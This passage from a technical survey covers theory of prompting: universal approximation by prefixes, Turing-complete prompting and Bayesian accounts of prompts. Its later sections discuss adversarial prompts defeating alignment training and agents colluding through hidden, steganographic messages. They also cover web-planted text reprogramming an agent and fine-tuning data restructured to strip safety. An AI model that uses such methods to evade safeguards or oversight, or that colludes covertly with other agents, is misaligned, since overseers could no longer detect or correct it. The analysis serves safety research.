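Prefixes of this length are still impractical in high dimensions, but so is any method that must handle every function in the class. Smoother functions need shorter prompts. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a prompt length of order $\varepsilon^{-p/(2s)}$ for functions of $p$ variables with smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives), using a transformer that can emulate other neural networks described in its prompt.

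Petrov and colleagues sketch how the result could extend to ordinary prompts. With suitable attention and position markers, $N$ prefix vectors per layer become on the order of $TN$ virtual tokens at the input. A sequence of real tokens can then encode each virtual token to the required precision, which multiplies the length by about $m\log_V(1/\varepsilon)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size.

### Why this is compatible with the limit on attention

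The ICLR paper proved that a prefix shrinks a head's attention to all content tokens by the same factor. In this model, that factor is close to zero, so nearly all the attention goes to the prefix. The input determines how that attention is divided among the control points. In the circle example, an input at 0° attends almost entirely to one control point, while an input at 45° splits its attention between two.

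So the construction changes how input tokens attend to the prefix, but not how they attend to each other. The model's fixed weights move information between input tokens in the same way for every task.

Petrov writes in his thesis that he set out to prove a limit but proved himself wrong. He made quick progress once he asked whether attention could act like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar stored example. He concludes that in-context learning can be as expressive as training.

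### Models without attention, and prompts as programs

The interpolation argument depends on attention, but universal in-context approximation does not. In a 2024 paper with Tom Lamb, Alasdair Paren, Torr and Bibi, which forms a chapter of the thesis, Petrov proved it for recurrent models, such as LSTMs and the newer Mamba, which keep only a fixed-size state as they process input.

A recurrent model's fixed-size state cannot store a prompt of unlimited length, so in this work the user's input comes before the prompt. For functions on token sequences, the prompt is a list of possible inputs, each followed by its correct output. The model stores the user's input, compares it with each listed input as it reads, and copies the output that follows a match. Finding weights for this by hand would have been laborious, so Petrov wrote a small programming language, LSRL, that compiles programs into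 the weights of a recurrent model. These programs ran much more stably on models that can multiply two internal signals.

For continuous functions of $d$ variables, the recurrent construction needs a prompt length of order $\varepsilon^{-d}$. Petrov suggests that recurrent models may therefore be more efficient than transformers at in-context approximation. But that comparison uses the loose bound for transformers, and the apparent advantage disappears under the direct count above.

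Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a different kind of universality, for exact computation on inputs of any length, in *Ask, and it shall be given* (published at ICLR in 2025). They showed that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that one transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. The prompt uses ordinary tokens and contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt.

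The transformer runs the program by writing out intermediate steps, as a language model does when it reasons before answering. If a Turing machine needs $t$ steps, the transformer needs on the order of $t\log t$. These steps are essential, because transformers that answer immediately cannot even compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. Unlike a list of control points, a short program can specify the right answer for infinitely many inputs.

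### Random weights are enough

In all of these results, the researchers chose the weights to make prompting work. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about the earlier proofs for transformers. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) removed this requirement for a simple model with one single-head softmax attention layer, no MLP, and random Gaussian weights. With probability 1, a soft prompt can make this model approximate any function in a broad class.

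The functions take a single token $x$ and return one number. The inputs lie on a compact manifold, a smooth, bounded surface of dimension $d_X$ in a space that may have many more dimensions. The functions must be Hölder continuous, meaning $|f(x) - f(y)| \leq L\lVert x-y\rVert^\alpha$ for some constant $L$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $\alpha = 1$, this is the bounded-slope condition from before.

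The prompt has one virtual token for each of $n$ sample points $x_i$, where the value $y_i$ of the function is known, possibly with noise. Hsu and Lai make the head compute an average of the $y_i$, weighting each by $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2)$. This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with bandwidth $h$. On a unit sphere, it is the same as the control-point average with $\lambda = 1/h^2$.

Petrov and colleagues arranged the weights so that the prefix could be written down directly. Hsu and Lai take the weights as given and solve for each prompt vector $p_i$:

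$$W_{1:d}\, p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad W_{d+1}\, p_i = \beta - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}, \qquad w_V^\top p_i = y_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $W$ is the scaled product of the query and key matrices, and $w_V$ is the column of the value matrix that the model reads out. Only the first $d+1$ rows of $W$ matter. The first two equations give the virtual token the right attention score, and the third gives it the right value. The constant $\beta$ raises the scores of all the virtual tokens, so that the input's attention weight on itself is almost zero.

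This gives $d+2$ equations, and $p_i$ has $d_h$ adjustable entries, where $d_h$ is the model's width. If the rows on the left are linearly independent, a solution exists for any function and any samples. Rows of random Gaussian weights are linearly independent with probability 1 as long as $d_h \geq d+2$. The same approach works when the embedding and the readout are random too. However, a different random model needs a different prompt, so whoever writes the prompt must know the weights.

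Up to logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d_X)}$, the best possible rate for learning such functions from noisy samples. The rate depends on the dimension of the surface, not that of the space around it. For $\alpha = 1$ and $d_X = 2$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes about four times as many virtual tokens.

The virtual tokens also have to get larger as the prompt gets longer, as they do in the control-point construction. Hsu and Lai's bounds on their norms are:

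| Random parts of the model | Growth of the bound on token norms |
|---|---|
| None (any fixed weights with independent rows) | $n^{2/(2\alpha+d_X)}$ |
| Attention | $n^{2/(2\alpha+d_X)}/\sqrt{d_h} + 1$ |
| Attention, embedding and readout | $n^{2/(2\alpha+d_X)}/d_h + \sqrt{d_h}$ |

In a wider model, each constraint is spread over more entries, so the tokens can be smaller. But in a fully random model, greater width also strengthens the input's attention to itself, and suppressing it requires a larger $\beta$. As width grows, the increase in $\beta$ eventually outweighs the reduction in token size.

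Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth function on the ordinary sphere, with noisy samples and a model of width 256. The prompted model was almost indistinguishable from the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and its error was consistent with the predicted rate. When only the attention weights were random, prompts found by gradient descent did slightly better than the constructed ones. In the fully random model, the constructed prompts worked, but gradient descent found no useful prompts. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to attention scores that were too large for gradient descent to work.

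They leave open whether the result extends to deeper models, to the other components of a real transformer, and to inputs of more than one token. One random layer may not be enough for longer inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer that meets certain conditions cannot memorise some simple sets of input and output sequences with any prompt, however long.

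## Whether the results hold for trained models, and what follows for safety

In one paper, Petrov, Torr and Bibi suggested that developers could in principle make a model safe by removing its dangerous skills, if prompts can only bring out what the model already has. In the other, they raised the possibility that a prompt can make a model compute anything, in which case no amount of safety training would be enough. Neither proof shows what prompts can do to a large model trained on ordinary text.

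### How the safety claims changed

The ICLR paper discusses safety in a single paragraph. It reasons from the claim that prompts cannot create new harmful behaviour. People have found adversarial prompts that get models to produce text their developers tried to prevent, so on this argument the behaviour must already have been in the model, and alignment training (further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless) only hid it. The paragraph adds, reassuringly, that because of the limits on prompting, a prompted model keeps its existing skills.

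Petrov and colleagues stated all this firmly in the first preprint, dated 30 October 2023. The version of 9 April 2024, which Petrov and colleagues published at ICLR, is more cautious on some points:

| Subject | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model towards new adversarial behaviours | Prompts and prefixes "cannot" | They "might be unable to" |
| Learning tasks that need new attention patterns | "cannot" | "may not be able to" |
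| In-context translation into a language the model has never seen | "will fail" | "will likely fail" |
| Pretrained skills | Prompting "will not destroy" them | Prompting "won't lose" them |
| Current alignment methods | They "just mask" undesirable skills | Unchanged |

Petrov and colleagues' 2023 NeurIPS workshop abstract still has "cannot", so the change came with the April version. The universality preprint had appeared on 22 February 2024, and the April version cites it in a footnote. The preprint probably explains the softer wording, although the ICLR reviewers may also have asked for it. Petrov kept the April wording in his 2025 thesis.

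The revision softened some claims but not others. The April introduction still states that these methods "cannot learn completely new behaviors". The conclusion about masking is also as strong as before, although its premise is now presented as only a possibility.

### What universality would mean for safety

In the ICML paper, Petrov and colleagues ask whether it is possible to prevent a transformer from behaving in undesirable ways. If every function has a prompt that produces it, so does every harmful function. They add that agents built on transformers might be able to collude in ways nobody could detect or interpret. But they warn that their proof requires attention and value matrices of a specific form, so these risks may not apply to real models.

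Petrov, Torr and Bibi don't spell out how universality could lead to collusion. One agent's message is part of another agent's prompt, so it could in principle reprogram the recipient. A human reader couldn't interpret a message made of encoded control points, but such a long string of strange tokens would be conspicuous. Hiding it in natural-looking text is a separate problem, for which the paper relies on other researchers' work on steganography, the practice of concealing messages inside innocent ones.

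Petrov writes in the thesis that if a deployed model were universal, alignment would be impossible, because some prompt would always get past the safeguards. He then gives a reason to doubt that this matters much. The proofs assume that the prompt contains a full specification of the target function, and someone who has that specification could compute the function without the model. He says the same of Turing-completeness, since anyone who can write the program into the prompt can run it elsewhere. He thinks the more realistic danger comes from prompts that combine new information with knowledge already in the weights.

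Petrov makes an exception for agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. An attacker might change how an agent behaves by placing a long passage on the web for it to read. The objection that the attacker doesn't need the model fails here, because even an attacker who already has the function lacks the agent's access to its user's files and accounts. Petrov distinguishes this attack from the malicious instructions that people already hide in web pages, because it would replace the model's behaviour instead of giving it a different instruction. Those existing attacks don't require universality, but replacing the model's behaviour would require a model far more programmable than anyone has shown trained models to be.

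Petrov suspects that even the best pretrained models are not strictly universal. The control points in his proof need large vectors when the target function is not smooth, but the normalisation layers in real models limit vector size. Real models also have limited numerical precision, and some share keys between heads in ways that can leave the attention matrices without the structure the proof requires. Hsu and Lai's later result for random weights does not require carefully arranged matrices, but it covers only a one-layer model that reads a single token.

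### A hypothesis about how prompts work in trained models

Neither the limit on attention nor the universality proof explains why prefixes work in practice, so Petrov and colleagues propose an explanation that draws on both. They suggest that a prefix may change how the model processes each token, while the pretrained attention patterns still mix information between tokens. They compare this to fine-tuning only the MLPs.

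The idea comes from an intermediate step in the universality proof. With a single attention head of the right form, a prefix can apply any continuous function $g$ to every token separately:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (g(x_1), \dots, g(x_T))$$

Applying the same function to each element of a sequence separately requires less special structure than the full construction for sequences, so Petrov, Torr and Bibi find it more plausible in a trained model. By itself, this element-wise mechanism could add 3 to every digit in a list, but it could not replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, because that depends on the other digits. If a pretrained attention head already passed those counts along, a prefix could control how the model uses them. The hypothesis therefore predicts that prompts can easily teach new tasks as long as the tasks need no new attention patterns.

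One of the group's experiments counts against that prediction. A small LoRA applied only to the MLPs taught the ICLR paper's toy model to count repeated digits, while a prefix of the same size failed completely. If a prefix worked like fine-tuning the MLPs, it should have learned at least some of the task. The hypothesis could still hold for models whose attention heads are better suited to prefixes, but the toy model doesn't support the word "easily".

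The researchers also suggest giving each layer at least one head of the form used in their proof, which would guarantee that the model can be prompted to apply any function to individual tokens. This would make the model more adaptable, but that adaptability would also make the safety concern more realistic.

### Prompts as evidence

Genewein and colleagues start from what training does to a model, without reference to attention. They assume that pretraining covers many tasks, and describe each task $\tau$ as a probability distribution over sequences. A model that minimises its prediction error over all of them learns to infer from the text so far which task it is facing. Ideally, it becomes a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$ for each task and updates it on the prompt $s$:

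$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\, P(\tau)$$

Its next prediction is the average of the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities. A prompt can therefore work by providing evidence about the task.

If the target is a single task with positive prior probability, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can raise that probability almost to one. Prompting then works as well as any method could. If the prior probability is zero, no evidence can raise it. Genewein and colleagues apply this case only to tasks that require substantially different behaviour from anything in pretraining, and admit that it is hard to tell which tasks those are for a large language model.

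A less obvious limit applies when the target is a mixture of tasks. Evidence tends to concentrate probability on one task, but the mixture requires the model to keep giving weight to several. Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions exactly. They pretrained small transformers and LSTMs on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For this training distribution, the ideal prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is that the next flip will be heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

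One target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of one head and five tails moves the ideal predictor to 2/8, or 0.25, and a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads moves it to 0.206. The other target was a coin with a heads probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely. The following calculation shows why prompting the ideal predictor does not solve this one:

| New flips seen | Best prediction of heads for the two-coin target | Pretrained predictor, no prompt | Pretrained predictor, prompt of 5 heads and 5 tails |
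|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The best predictor soon assigns high probability to the 0.8 coin, so its prediction settles at 0.8, while the pretrained predictor's prediction keeps moving towards 1. A balanced prompt makes the pretrained predictor respond more slowly, because the prompt acts as evidence of a fair coin. An unbalanced prompt would make its first prediction worse.

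Genewein and colleagues tuned prompts and weights on sequences of 50 coin flips and tested them on 2,048 sequences of 200. For the single coin, they compared four kinds of prefix, including every possible prompt of six real flips. Only a soft prompt of six virtual tokens performed optimally. It did so in both types of network and got only slightly worse beyond the 50 flips it was tuned for. Most methods that changed the weights also did very well. For the two-coin target, soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal, whereas changing the weights could.

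Genewein and colleagues also found that soft prompts could turn untrained transformers, whose weights were still random, into good predictors of coin flips. This doesn't fit the idea that prompts only elicit existing skills, because an untrained network has none. The learned vectors must have steered the network's random circuitry in ways that the Bayesian account does not cover, and Genewein and colleagues say the limits of this effect are unclear. They found nothing comparable for ordinary tokens, which are all that most users and attackers can control.

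### Translating an unseen language

The ICLR paper makes one prediction that researchers can test on large models. Petrov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that in-context learning would fail at translating into a language the model had never seen, even with many translation pairs in the prompt. They contrasted this with algorithmic tasks such as fitting a linear model, which transformers can learn from examples in the prompt by using general procedures acquired in pretraining.

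Petrov's thesis describes a test on Kalamang, a language with a single published grammar book. He reports that Tanzer and colleagues (2024) gave large commercial models parts of the book in the prompt and found that the models translated nearly as well as a human. He adds that Aycock and colleagues (2025) later traced this success to the book's parallel examples (sentences paired with their translations) and found that the models made little effective use of the grammatical explanations.

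The later finding weakens the claim that a model can learn a language by studying its grammar. But it does not support the 2023 prediction that translation pairs would not be enough, since the Kalamang results suggest that pairs help a great deal. In defense of the prediction, the models may plausibly have been combining skills they already had, such as matching words across sentences and copying phrases. However, if translating a new language counts as combining old skills, it is hard to say in advance which tasks are new enough for prompting to fail.

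The amount of information a prompt can hold sets a clearer limit. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves that the amount a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. Counting gives a similar limit for ordinary tokens, since each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits. A prompt that assigns an arbitrary one of 4,921 answers to each of 4,921 words therefore needs at least 4,000 tokens, even if the model reads it perfectly. That is a modest length for current models, so the size of a vocabulary list does not by itself prevent a model from learning a new language from a prompt.

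Petrov and colleagues also cite as support the observation by Kossen and colleagues (2023) that examples in the prompt could not overcome what a model had learned in pretraining. They attribute this to the limit on attention, but a strong prior in a Bayesian predictor would have a similar effect. The observation therefore does not show which explanation is right.

### Whether adversarial prompts reveal masked skills

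The argument that alignment training only masks harmful skills assumes that prompts cannot create new behaviour, which is now doubtful. Universality shows that the assumption is false for some models, the untrained networks show that it is false for soft prompts on a simple task, and the Kalamang studies show that a prompt can supply a lot of new knowledge.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on how attention works. If a short prompt leads a model to give detailed information that the prompt does not contain, the information must have come from the weights. Twenty ordinary tokens carry at most about 300 bits, which is far too little to encode detailed answers to many different questions. So when one short adversarial prompt gets a model to give many such answers, alignment training has left the knowledge in the weights.

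The Bayesian account describes how masking could happen. Suppose alignment training reduces the prior probability of some behaviour to one in a million. If every token of a prompt is twice as likely under that behaviour as under the alternatives, 20 tokens bring the odds to about even, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Only a prior of zero would rule the behaviour out. The calculation doesn't predict how many tokens an attack would need, because real models are not ideal Bayesian predictors and safety training may also change how they respond to such evidence.

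The argument is weaker for harmful behaviour that combines harmless skills. The ICLR paper found that a prefix could combine two pretrained skills to perform a task the model had never seen. Similarly, a model that can write persuasive letters and imitate an official tone can write a fraudulent letter, even if it never learned fraud as a separate skill. Alignment training may then have nothing to remove except abilities that users want. When a long prompt describes the harmful behaviour in full, its success is little evidence of what the model knew beforehand.

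### Prompting preserves the weights, and fine-tuning may not

Prompting preserves the skills of the stored model because it leaves the weights fixed. Full fine-tuning changes the weights and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning new ones.

A prompt can still suppress skills while it is present. In the ICLR paper's four-task model, a prefix for sorting in ascending order cut accuracy on each of the other tasks from about 25% to zero. Petrov and colleagues describe preservation as a way to maintain a model's desirable properties. Refusing harmful requests is one such property, but adversarial prompts get around it without changing any weights.

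Petrov and colleagues point out that a prefix can change what a model does without changing its relative attention over the content, and take this as evidence that attention patterns alone cannot explain behaviour. Someone who inspected all of a head's attention would still see some of it move to the prefix, but could not tell from that what the prefix was doing.

Fine-tuning can cause a lasting loss of safety. *Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras and colleagues, 2025), which Petrov co-authored, studies models fine-tuned for specific tasks with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions. It shows that a malicious user can restructure a harmless-looking dataset so that the fine-tuned model complies with more harmful requests and still performs reasonably well on the task. The researchers found that mixing in examples of safe behaviour, written in the same format and prompting style as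 the task data, restored safety more effectively than existing methods, with similar performance on the task.
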